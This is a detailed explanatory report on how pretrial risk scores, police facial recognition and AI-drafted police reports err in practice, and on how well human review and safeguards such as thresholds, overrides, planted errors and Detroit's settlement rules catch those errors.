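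Whether this improved decisions depends on the weight given to each kind of harm. The more harmful Imai and colleagues assumed cash bail to be, the more often their analysis favoured giving judges the score. Under other weights, the result was unclear or favoured judges without it. They also point out that a risk score estimates only what a person will do if released, so it can't distinguish a defendant whom bail would deter from one who would be arrested again either way, or from one whom bail would make more likely to offend.

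In *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. The county made this decision before the results were available, as the two-year follow-up had only just begun.

### Is the judge a fail-safe?

Defenders of risk scores often respond to worries about errors by pointing out that the judge makes the final decision. This discretion works as a fail-safe only if judges notice when the score is wrong and then make a better decision than they would by following it.

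Kentucky made a risk score a required part of bail decisions in 2011. Stevenson (2018) found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* that judges changed their bail practices at first but drifted back toward their old habits. Releases rose only slightly, and missed hearings and new arrests did not fall as supporters had hoped. A simulation that replayed past cases and assumed judges follow the score would not have predicted this drift.

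Judges may also respond to a recommendation for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes research on Kentucky in which adding a recommendation changed bail decisions even when the risk prediction stayed the same. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimates that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. One possible reason is that the recommendation gives a judge some protection from blame if a released defendant commits a crime. Measuring how often judges agree with the score would not distinguish this motive from automation bias.

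Public pressure can have the opposite effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. They returned to normal shortly afterwards, and defendants' misconduct barely changed.

Angelova and colleagues (2023) conducted the most direct test of judges' overrides, using 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. The researchers compared each judge with the score at the same release rate. For a judge who released 83% of defendants, for example, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had released the 83% with the lowest scores.

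Some of those low-scoring defendants had stayed in jail, so the researchers estimated the missing outcomes from differences between judges. For example, if judges who release 80% of a low-scoring group see misconduct in 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 15%, a straight-line trend gives 16% for a judge who releases everyone. This works only if cases reach judges more or less at random and the trend stays straight up to full release.

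On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of judges did worse than the score when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had overruled it at random. The other 10% did better than the score and seemed to make good use of information outside the formula, such as mental illness or drug problems. The less accurate judges overreacted to recent events, such as hearing a case in which another released defendant was charged with serious violence.

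These results seem to conflict with those from Dane County, where commissioners did better than the score alone. But the studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues judged the PSA at its own recommended level of strictness, so its many unnecessary bail orders counted against it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so they compared only how well the judges and the score ranked defendants. The two places also used different scores. A score can rank people better than a judge does and still do more harm if local policy sets too strict a threshold for release.

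A judge's general freedom to disagree with the score is therefore not a reliable fail-safe. Most judges in the mid-Atlantic city often overruled the score but did not pick out the cases it had got wrong. Leaving decisions to the 10% who did better is impractical, because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify them. A judge who distrusts the score also has no safe state to fall back on.

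A narrower check might work better. A person who talks to the defendant could discover that a record belongs to someone else, which the formula can't do, though the study didn't measure how well judges catch this error. A court could require the judge to confirm the record and state a specific reason for each override, then compare later outcomes across those reasons. Zottola and colleagues similarly advised Pennington County to clarify its override procedures and monitor how overrides affect decisions.

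### The COMPAS dispute

Even a score with complete outcome data can't be fair in every sense. The best-known dispute is over COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether someone will offend again. R Street Institute (2023) lists the tool's types of input, including criminal history, substance use, family and employment, but notes that the company keeps the specifics secret.

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published *Machine Bias*, an analysis of COMPAS scores in Broward County, Florida. It found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were much more likely than comparable white defendants to have received a high-risk score, and that white defendants who reoffended were more likely than comparable Black defendants to have received a low-risk score. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

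Both claims can be true. A score is calibrated across groups if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. The invented score below has only two levels and is perfectly calibrated. The groups differ only in their base rate, the share of people who are arrested again.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 400 | 300 |
| Scored high, and share arrested again | 500, 60% | 250, 60% |
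| Scored low, and share arrested again | 500, 20% | 750, 20% |
| Not arrested again but scored high | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Arrested again but scored low | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

In both groups, 60% of people with high scores are arrested again and 40% are not. But among people who are not arrested again, those in group A are more than twice as likely to have a high score as those in group B, because group A has more people with high scores.

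The general relationship follows from counting. Let p be a group's base rate, s the sensitivity, f the share of people who aren't arrested again but have a high score, and v the share of high scorers who are arrested again. Out of all people in the group, a share ps is correctly scored high and a share (1 − p)f is wrongly scored high, so

v = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Rearranging gives

f = s × p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v

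If two groups have the same v and s but different p, they must have different f, except in trivial cases such as a perfect score, where v is 1 and f is 0. Better data or a more sophisticated model can reduce the errors, but no imperfect score that flags anyone correctly can make v, s and f all equal across the groups while their base rates differ.

Courts could equalise the error rates by using a different threshold for each group, but then two people with the same estimated risk would be treated differently because of their race. Choosing between these kinds of fairness is a moral and legal question. Leaving race out of the inputs doesn't avoid that choice, because criminal records and arrest rates still differ between groups.

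The base rates may also be wrong. If police patrol one group's neighbourhoods more heavily, people there are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. A score could then be perfectly calibrated for arrests while overestimating how often that group commits crimes. Neither ProPublica's test nor Northpointe's can detect this, because both use the same arrest records.

### Errors in the federal prison score

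Ordinary mistakes in building a score can also harm people. The First Step Act of 2018 required the US Justice Department to develop a risk tool for federal prisoners. The resulting tool, PATTERN, assigns points for factors such as age, criminal history and behaviour in prison, and places each person in one of four risk categories. People in the two lowest categories can generally use credits from prison programmes to move to home confinement or supervised release earlier, so a few points can determine when someone leaves prison.

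In 2021, researchers revalidating the tool for the department found errors in how it had been specified and scored. These errors had put thousands of prisoners in the wrong category. The department introduced a corrected version, PATTERN 1.3, in 2022.

This was mainly a failure of verification, which should be easy for a point system. An independent team could have scored a sample of prisoners from the written rules and compared the results with the software's. A high accuracy score across the whole prison population would not have revealed the problem, because a tool can rank most people well and still put many of those near a cut-off in the wrong category.

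The law requires the department to revalidate PATTERN every year. Selective labels are less of an obstacle here than with pretrial scores, because most federal prisoners are eventually released and researchers can follow them. The department's 2023 review found that PATTERN, with its scoring errors corrected, predicted reoffending well overall but still overestimated or underestimated the risk for some racial groups.

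## Facial recognition in policing: laboratory accuracy and wrongful arrests

Pretrial risk scores affect people whom police have already arrested, whereas facial recognition helps police decide whom to arrest. Facial recognition is easier to test in one respect, because a face in a picture either belongs to a given person or doesn't, and detaining that person doesn't stop testers from checking. The best software now makes very few errors in laboratory tests. Yet American police have arrested at least 15 people since 2019 because of false matches, according to an American Civil Liberties Union count cited in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

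Police use facial recognition in two main ways. In a retrospective search, software looks through a database, such as photographs of people in custody, for faces similar to a picture of an unknown suspect. In live recognition, cameras scan everyone who walks past, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. A false match in a retrospective search can make a suspect of someone hundreds of miles from the crime, while a wrong live alert leads officers to stop a passer-by, who can at least show identification.

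### Scores and thresholds

A neural network turns each face into a list of numbers, and developers train it so that two photographs of the same person give similar lists. The software scores how similar two lists are and counts pairs that score above a chosen threshold as matches. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, which pair two different people, but increases missed matches, where the software fails to connect two photographs of the same person.

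A similarity score measures how closely two faces resemble each other, not the probability that they belong to the same person. Software in Jacksonville, Florida, flagged Jalil Richardson as an "85 percent match" for a man who had sold a stolen car. Reason reports that Richardson lived 400 miles away and that time cards showed he was at work during the sale. He spent 86 days in custody. The chance that he was the seller depended on how many other people would have scored as high and on whether the seller's photograph was in the database.

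### How NIST tests algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known tests of facial recognition. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* explains that developers, mostly companies, submit sealed prototype software, which NIST runs on four sets of pictures: mugshots, side views, webcam images and "wild" photographs taken without a standard pose. Testers count how often the software misses people who are in the database and how often it returns a match for people who aren't. An earlier round used more than 30 million photographs of 14.4 million people, enough to measure even rare errors.

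ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a missed-match rate of 0.15% for a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC. In August 2026 the French company Idemia announced that it had come first in all of NIST's mugshot tests, including one with a database of 12 million people, according to ID Tech's *IDEMIA reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026). That ranking compares Idemia with its competitors, but police also need to know how often the software makes mistakes on their own images.

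Accuracy also differs between demographic groups. A 2019 NIST study of 189 algorithms found that when software compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and Black faces as for white ones. In database searches, Black women had the highest false-match rates, although some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups.

### The search tool in the UK's police database

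British police run about 25,000 searches a month on the Police National Database, which holds around 19 million custody images. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of the database's search tool, made by the German company Cognitec. The test used photographs of 401 volunteers, including actors, extras and police cadets, and a database of about 180,000 custody images.

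With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. But a search with no threshold always returns someone, even when the person in the picture isn't in the database. The table shows the results at different thresholds.

| Threshold | Person in database: found | Person absent: false match | False match, white women | False match, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
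| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.1% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 3.2% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 14.9% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, searches for Black women who weren't in the database gave a false match nearly 100 times as often as searches for white women. The risk falls on people in the database who look like the person in the picture, because they may become suspects. The laboratory adds that the mix of people police search for can affect who comes under suspicion more than the software's bias does.

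Real searches are harder than this test. The volunteers' photographs were in focus, showed the whole face and had about 200 pixels between the eyes. A shop camera may capture a small, shadowed face from above.

The real database is also more than 100 times as large, which gives the software many more chances to find a lookalike. If each batch of 180,000 images carried an independent 0.2% risk of a false match, the rate at a threshold of 0.85, the risk for the whole database would be 1 − 0.998^105, or about 19%. This estimate is probably too high, because a few easily confused faces may account for many of the false matches, but the risk would still be well above 0.2%.

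Police also don't know how often the culprit is missing from the database. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 searches with poor images, the software finds 60% of the culprits who are in the database and returns an innocent person in 30% of searches when the culprit is missing. If 800 culprits are in the database, the searches produce 480 true matches and 60 false ones, so 11% of matches are wrong. If only 200 are in it, there are 120 true matches and 240 false ones, so two-thirds are wrong.

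### The dispute over the threshold

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month.

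In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost only about seven true matches in every 100. The number of matches fell much more in real searches, perhaps because most of the lost matches were false, or because real images score so low that a strict threshold also rejects many true matches. The published figures don't show which explanation is right, but either one makes the laboratory results a poor guide to real searches.

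The Home Office's *Summary* (2025), published that December, states that at the setting police use, the tool finds more than 99% of people in the database. In the laboratory's table, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower, where the differences between groups are large. The department refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold police were using.

The Home Office argues that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every match, and that police must find other evidence before acting. The laboratory tested only the software, so its results don't measure how well those checks work. The Home Office said that police had reissued their training and guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces use the tool. The data protection regulator, the ICO, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology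 report* (2025) that it had only just learned of the bias.

The Home Office has also bought a replacement algorithm from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports no errors on the same volunteers' photographs within one range of thresholds. This is a clear improvement over the Cognitec tool, but the laboratory identified the error-free range from the same photographs it used to measure accuracy. By the 3/n rule, finding no errors among 401 volunteers is also consistent with the software failing on up to about 0.7% of people, even with good pictures. The government plans to make the algorithm available to police in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*.

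### What a live alert means

Imagine that live cameras scan 100,000 faces, 20 of which belong to people on the watchlist. The software detects 90% of the listed people and falsely matches 0.1% of everyone else:

20 × 0.9 = 18 true alerts

99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100 false alerts

Only about 15% of the alerts are right, although the software correctly ignores 99.9% of the people who aren't listed. Unlisted people outnumber listed ones by about 5,000 to one, so even a 0.1% error rate produces more false alerts than true ones.

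Published police figures are much better than those in the example. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* reports that police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces in a 2026 trial and got 209 alerts, eight of them wrong. That is about 22 true alerts and 0.9 false ones per 100,000 faces. The example had a similar number of true alerts, 18, so nearly all the difference comes from the trial's false-match rate, which was more than 100 times lower. According to Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*, London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) reported 12 false alerts from more than 3 million faces in a year, or 0.4 per 100,000.

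Police can achieve such low rates with a high threshold and a short watchlist. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) describes the National Physical Laboratory's test of the Met's system. At one threshold, the software detected 89% of people on the watchlist. It falsely matched 0.017% of other people with a watchlist of 10,000 and 0.002% with a watchlist of 1,000. In the example above, those rates would produce about 17 and 2 false alerts, respectively.

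The police figures don't include the number of wanted people who walked past without an alert, so if a force raised the threshold to reduce false alerts, the public wouldn't see that it was also catching fewer suspects. A threshold that works for one product may be wrong for another. Campaigners pointed out that Essex Police took its threshold of 0.6 from tests of NEC's software, although the force uses a different company's, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*.

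Even if false alerts are rare, the person stopped can find it hard to disprove one. In February 2024 the Met's cameras flagged Shaun Thompson, a community worker, as a man wanted for a serious assault. Ball (2026), in *Britain's Facial Recognition Boom Runs on Police Policy, Not Statute*, reports that the software had confused him with his brother, and that officers held him for 30 minutes and tried to take his fingerprints. Thompson says his bank cards and passport didn't convince them.

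### UK rules in late 2026

The UK has no statute specifically on police facial recognition, whereas the EU's AI Act restricts live use. British forces set their own policies within general laws on data protection, human rights and equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police, partly because the force had not done enough to guard against bias. In April 2026 the High Court upheld the Met's policy in a case brought by Thompson and the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch. Thompson decided to appeal.

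In November 2026 the government promised a new law and an independent regulator with the power to pause deployments. Biometric Update reports that police would also have to show evidence from independent tests that their software doesn't discriminate by age, gender or race. The planned Police Reform Bill had not yet reached Parliament. In Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*, the commissioner, William Webster, asks whether the regulator will have enough resources and who will judge whether a particular use works.

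### From a shop camera to Robert Williams's arrest

In October 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. Facial recognition software wrongly matched a frame from the shop's video to an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and daughters and held him for about 30 hours. The city later agreed to pay him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*).

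Four people could have stopped the mistake:

1. The examiner. Hill (2024), in the New York Times article *Facial Recognition Led to Wrongful Arrests*, reports that the search returned 243 faces and that Williams was ninth on the list. The examiner judged him the best match, ahead of eight people whom the software had ranked higher.
2. The detective. The examiner's report warned that the match was only a lead and not grounds for arrest. The detective could have checked where Williams was during the theft, but instead put his photograph in a lineup of six.
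3. The witness. A security contractor picked Williams from the lineup. She had never seen the thief in person, only the same video that the software had used.
4. The magistrate. ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* says Williams's lawsuit alleged that the detective left important facts out of the warrant application, which misled the magistrate who approved it.

The ACLU also says Detroit had no policy on facial recognition at the time and had not trained officers in its risks. The police department replied that general policies on technology, identification and arrests were in force, according to WXYZ's *Detroit Police Department and ACLU reach agreement over use of facial recognition*.

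### Why a lineup may not confirm a match

A witness who saw the culprit in person can make the same mistake as the software. The software picks the person in the database who looks most like the culprit, so when it is wrong, the innocent suspect is often a lookalike. The lineup makes this worse because, as the ACLU argued in another case, police choose the other people in it for their resemblance to the suspect rather than to the culprit. The innocent suspect may therefore look more like the culprit than anyone else in the lineup.

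Suppose a witness picks the real culprit 80% of the time. If police suspect an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, and he looks nothing like the culprit, the witness might pick him 5% of the time. If software found him because of his resemblance, the figure might be 50%. Police who thought him equally likely to be guilty or innocent before the lineup should be 94% sure of his guilt after the witness picks him in the first case, but only 62% sure in the second:

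0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.50) = 62%

The ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition* says that lineups based only on a match led to every known wrongful arrest with the technology in Detroit. The same problem weakens the Home Office's safeguard, because the operator and the investigating officer look at the same two pictures. Their errors are likely to coincide, as errors did in the separately written programs that Butler and Finelli discussed.

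### Automation bias in face matching

People find it hard to match unfamiliar faces even without a misleading suggestion. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to look for a target face in lists of candidates chosen by software. Participants made errors in more than half of the trials with adult faces. Passport officers who used such software every day did no better than students, but specially trained facial examiners outperformed both groups by 20 percentage points.

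A computer's answer can also bias people's judgement. Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, showed people pairs of faces labelled as the same person or as different people. Most labels were correct, but participants were less accurate when the label was wrong. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that such labels shifted people's ratings of how similar two faces were. The effect was about the same whether participants thought the label came from a computer or a person.

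An arrest in Reno, Nevada, suggests that police can trust a facial recognition match over an identity document, although they might be more careful than the participants in these experiments, whose mistakes had no serious consequences. A casino's system flagged Jason Killinger as a man the casino had banned, but his driving licence showed a different name. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer suspected him of conspiring with someone at the state's motor vehicle department and arrested him. The officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened.

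### Detroit's safeguards

The agreement that settled Williams's lawsuit, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024), contains detailed rules:

- Police may search only with still images, and only when investigating serious violent crimes or home invasions. A theft from a shop, as in Williams's case, would not qualify.
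- A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. The report must describe any defects in the picture and say how many other photographs of the candidate are in the database. If there are five and the software matched only the oldest, a detective has reason for doubt.
- Before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that there is reliable evidence against the suspect apart from the match. Only someone who saw the culprit in person may view the lineup, and the officer who shows it must not know which person is the suspect.
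- An arrest requires further independent evidence beyond a match and a lineup, as well as approval from two commanding officers.

The city also agreed to audit past arrests that followed a match, and the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

These rules are a better fail-safe than a judge's freedom to overrule a risk score, because a detective can usually keep investigating, which is a reasonable safe state. Delay can leave a dangerous person free, but the check is often quick. Richardson's time cards could have cleared him before his arrest. Angela Lipps, of Tennessee, spent months in jail over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Her bank records showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud, according to Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work*.

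There is little evidence yet on whether Detroit's rules have prevented wrongful arrests. The ACLU of Michigan describes three such arrests in the city over roughly four years. At that rate, there would be a 22% chance of two years without a new case even if the rules had no effect. The department must report each week how many searches it ran and how many leads they produced, but the agreement doesn't require it to count wrong leads.

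A written rule can also fail if officers ignore it. According to a complaint by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police arrested for check fraud in 2024, police policy in Florence, Kentucky, already treated a match as only a lead. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let his lawsuit against the detective go ahead in November 2026 and ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an uncorroborated AI match.

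### The police case for the technology

Police argue that facial recognition finds people they would otherwise miss. TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws* reports the Metropolitan Police's claim that its live cameras have led to more than 3,000 arrests in two years. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed fixed cameras during a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, and that police made 173 arrests, one of which led to a two-year sentence for a registered sex offender. Retrospective searches can also identify missing or dead people when other methods wouldn't work.

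These benefits are plausible, particularly for live searches for people already wanted by a court, where officers need only confirm who someone is. Their size is harder to judge because an arrest may not lead to a conviction, police might have found some of these people anyway, and the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions from live recognition. The Home Office says crime fell around Croydon when the cameras were there, but without a comparison area, this doesn't show that the cameras caused the fall.

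### Why the count of wrongful arrests is incomplete

As of April 2026, the ACLU had counted 14 publicly known wrongful arrests involving facial recognition in the United States, and by June it had counted at least 15. A case becomes known only if someone discovers that police used facial recognition and makes it public. Many defendants never learn how police found them, and some may plead guilty to get out of jail or lack the money to sue. There is also no national total of searches, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the 15 cases.

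British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but Wilding and Boffey note that nobody knows how many people officers have questioned after a false match. In 2026 Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer, said he planned to sue Thames Valley Police after facial recognition wrongly matched him to a burglar.

Counts of false matches also leave out wrongful arrests in which the software identified the face correctly. WUSF's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) describes a supermarket manager whom Jacksonville deputies charged with soliciting a child online. Someone else had taken his photographs from the internet and sent them to an undercover officer. Facial recognition correctly identified the man in the pictures, but police didn't establish who had sent them. The manager spent a night in jail,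 had to live apart from his children and lost $45,000 to missed wages and legal fees.

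## AI-written police reports: proofreading as the safeguard

A detective can check a facial recognition match against other evidence before making an arrest. An error in a police report is harder to catch because the report is often the only official account of what happened, as Jay Stanley of the ACLU points out in Route Fifty's *Slow approach to law enforcement AI could combat errors and bias* (2025). Prosecutors use reports to decide on charges, and *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) traces how reports also influence detention, plea bargains and trial strategy. If the defendant pleads guilty, a court may never test the report. At a trial, the officer typically relies on the report to remember events from months or years earlier, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement*.

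Several companies now sell software that drafts police reports. The best documented is Draft One, announced in April 2024 by Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras. The main safeguard is the officer, who has to read and correct the draft.

### From body-camera audio to a draft

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2025) describes the process:

1. When the officer stops recording, the camera uploads the audio and the software transcribes it. The officer can request a draft about five minutes later.
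2. The officer selects one or more recordings and enters the type of incident, the level of any charge and whether police made an arrest.
3. The officer chooses a length, from about 200 to 800 words, and can dictate extra details.
4. A large language model turns the transcript and these details into a narrative.
5. The officer accepts or discards the draft. After editing and signing an accepted draft, the officer submits it to a supervisor or pastes it into another company's records system.

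Draft One uses the audio but not the video, so the draft leaves out anything that nobody said aloud. Axon advises officers to describe what they see as they work and to repeat what people tell them. The transcript can also be wrong. *Towards AI-Driven Policing* (2025) tested transcription of body-camera footage and found that it was less accurate in chaotic, high-stakes scenes.

In December 2025 an AI program in Heber City, Utah, wrote a police report in which an officer turned into a frog. Police said the body camera had picked up the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* playing in the background, according to Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026). Nobody would believe that report, but if the film had been a crime drama, the program might have added a believable threat or confession.

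Prosecutors in King County, Washington, described a less obvious error in an otherwise excellent AI-assisted report, which mentioned an officer who had not been at the scene. An officer who signs such a report and vouches for it in court has given false testimony, and defence lawyers can bring that up in later cases too.

### The safeguards and their settings

Draft One has five main safeguards, and police agencies control most of them.

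| Safeguard | What it does | Agency's control |
|---|---|---|
| Blanks | The officer must fill in or delete bracketed blanks before submitting | Axon lists no setting for this |
| Planted errors | The officer must delete absurd sentences that the software has added | Optional |
| Minimum edits | The officer must change 10% to 40% of the words | Optional, and the agency can choose a warning instead of a block |
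| Signed statement | The officer types their name below a statement that the report is accurate | Required, but the agency can change the wording |
| Limits on offence type | By default, the software gives no draft for a felony or an incident with an arrest | The agency can remove or extend the limits |

The blanks mark details the model lacks, such as a suspect's height. Axon also presents them as protection against invented facts, because it instructs the model to leave a blank when information is missing. But this works only when the model detects that a detail is missing. A 2025 project at Carnegie Mellon University tested three kinds of generative AI. In one assault case, the input stated that the victim had not gone to a medical facility and gave no reason, but the AI wrote that the victim had refused to go. Filling in blanks elsewhere in that report would not have corrected the claim.

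The minimum-edit rule measures how much text changes, not whether the changes make the report more accurate. Moving words around counts, and so does filling in a blank. An officer could meet a 10% threshold by doing that and cutting a sentence, without checking the rest of the report.

By default, Axon has officers sign a statement that the report matches their recollection, which may be incomplete. Associated Press (2024) interviewed an Oklahoma City sergeant who called his AI-drafted report "100% accurate", although it included a detail he didn't remember hearing. He would have had to check the recording to know whether the detail was right. Reading a draft first could also influence what an officer remembers. In RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), an interview with three policing and data specialists, the criminologist Ian Adams argues that officers will remember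 less about an event if they review a report instead of writing it.

The limits on offence type are, in principle, the strongest of these safeguards. They have a reasonable safe state, because the officer can still write the report in the usual way, and the default settings exclude AI drafts from the cases in which someone is most likely to lose their liberty. But agencies can remove the limits, and the software relies on the officer to enter the incident type, charge and arrest correctly. Axon notes that an agency can use the audit trail to see whether an officer changed these entries after the software blocked a draft, but this helps only if someone checks the trail.

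The software can also let unread text through. Officers can copy up to half a draft, 250 characters at a time, before they have to sign. Axon told one Colorado police department about a bug that had let officers get around the safeguards at least three times, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

### Planted errors as a test of the reviewer

Planting errors in draft reports could, in principle, show how carefully officers read them. If an officer catches 8 of 10 planted errors, the estimated detection rate is 80%. If the same officer also corrects four real errors, the draft probably contained about five (4 / 0.8 = 5), so about one probably remains.

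This estimate assumes real errors are as hard to spot as planted ones. It is also imprecise with so few errors, since catching 8 of 10 is compatible with a true detection rate from 44% to 97%.

One of Axon's examples of a planted error is "The international spy network was revealed to be a group of highly trained squirrels." Someone who knew nothing about the incident could spot and delete that sentence. But to notice that a report says the wrong person held a knife, an officer has to compare the text with a clear memory or with the recording.

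Imagine an officer who reviews 100 drafts containing 100 planted absurdities and 50 real errors. Ten of the real errors are as absurd as the frog, and 40 are believable. The officer catches 98 of the planted errors, all ten of the absurd real ones and 16 of the believable ones. A supervisor who knows that the officer corrected 26 real errors would estimate the total as

26 / 0.98 ≈ 26.5

and conclude that at most one error remained. In fact, 24 remain, and the officer's detection rate for real errors is 52%. If the planted errors had the same mix as the real ones, 20 absurd and 80 believable, the officer would have caught about 52 of them. The estimate would then be 26 / 0.52 = 50, which is correct.

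Draft One doesn't appear to produce even the inflated 98% figure. The software blocks the report until the officer has removed every planted error, so all submitted reports look equally clean. The audit entries that Axon lists record draft requests, signatures and settings changes, but not how many planted errors an officer missed at first. The feature therefore makes officers look through the text but doesn't measure how well they check it. It may still stop someone from submitting a draft completely unread.

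Extra sentences also can't test whether an officer notices missing facts. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on AI in legal drafting, explains that nothing in a text shows what it leaves out, so a reviewer has to redo the work to find what is missing. Omissions may be the most common error. *One note in three* (2026) cites audits of AI-drafted medical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. The share in police reports could differ, but a draft written from audio alone is likely to leave a lot out.

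In a more realistic test, the Carnegie Mellon researchers asked experienced officers to correct prewritten reports that contained invented facts, omissions and events in the wrong order. The officers missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife. The Federation of American Scientists' memo, written by the project's organiser, gives no detection rates. The officers had no training in editing AI-written text and were taking part in a university exercise, so they might do better at work, though they might also do worse at the end of a long shift.

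Police could run such tests on live reports, as the memo suggests. But a believable planted error that an officer misses could end up in a criminal case, so the software would have to record every planted error and remove any that remained before the report became official.

### Report-writing time in New Hampshire

Draft One's main selling point is speed. Axon's publicity quoted an officer at an agency testing the product, who claimed it cut report-writing time by 82%. In *No Man's Hand*, Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024) tested this with 85 patrol officers in Manchester, New Hampshire. They randomly assigned 42 officers to use Draft One and 43 to write as usual, then used the police records system to time 755 reports from opening to submission.

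They found no significant saving. In the main analysis, reports took about 30 minutes less with Draft One, but because a few times were extremely long, the result was compatible with anything from 107 minutes saved to 48 minutes added. A second analysis, which used a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of extreme values, was compatible with anything from about 20% less time to 20% more. The trial therefore rules out a saving near 82%, at least in Manchester, but not a modest one. In the 2026 interview, Adams said that more and more agencies had since found the same when using the tool themselves.

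One reason may be that a report involves much more than the narrative, such as separate entries for every witness and piece of property. Another may be the time spent editing. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* quotes an account of the trial in which officers spent significant time fixing inaccuracies, cutting irrelevant material and adding facts the software had missed. Still, about half of the officers who used Draft One believed it had saved them time.

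The trial did not measure accuracy, and the time officers spend on a report doesn't show whether it is accurate. If officers in a later trial finished much faster, the drafts might have improved, or the officers might have stopped checking them. The lack of a time saving in Manchester may be a good sign if it means officers were correcting the text.

### Comparing drafts with the footage

No published study appears to have measured how many errors survive officers' review in real use. Mustafa and Husain (2026), in *From Weapons to Events*, report that earlier studies judged police audio tools by adoption and time saved. They know of no work on police footage that checks whether each reported event appears in the recording, or whether words are attributed to the right speaker.

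They made such a check using four experimental systems that analyse both pictures and sound. On 27 publicly released British body-camera recordings, totalling 118 minutes, their own system did best on most measures. Even so, the recordings did not support 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong speaker. In a police report, attributing words to the wrong speaker could make an officer's suggestion look like a suspect's admission.

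These figures don't apply directly to Draft One, which is a different product. Mustafa and Husain also warn that their recordings, mostly from news outlets, overrepresent severe and high-profile incidents. No officer corrected the output, so the study shows how many errors a reviewer might face but not how many would remain after review.

British police have tried a related tool. The Open University's *Findings from an evaluation of the pilot application of AI* describes software that Hertfordshire Constabulary used to turn recorded interviews with domestic abuse victims into witness statements. The evaluation found invented details in the software's statements, which were less readable on average than those officers wrote.

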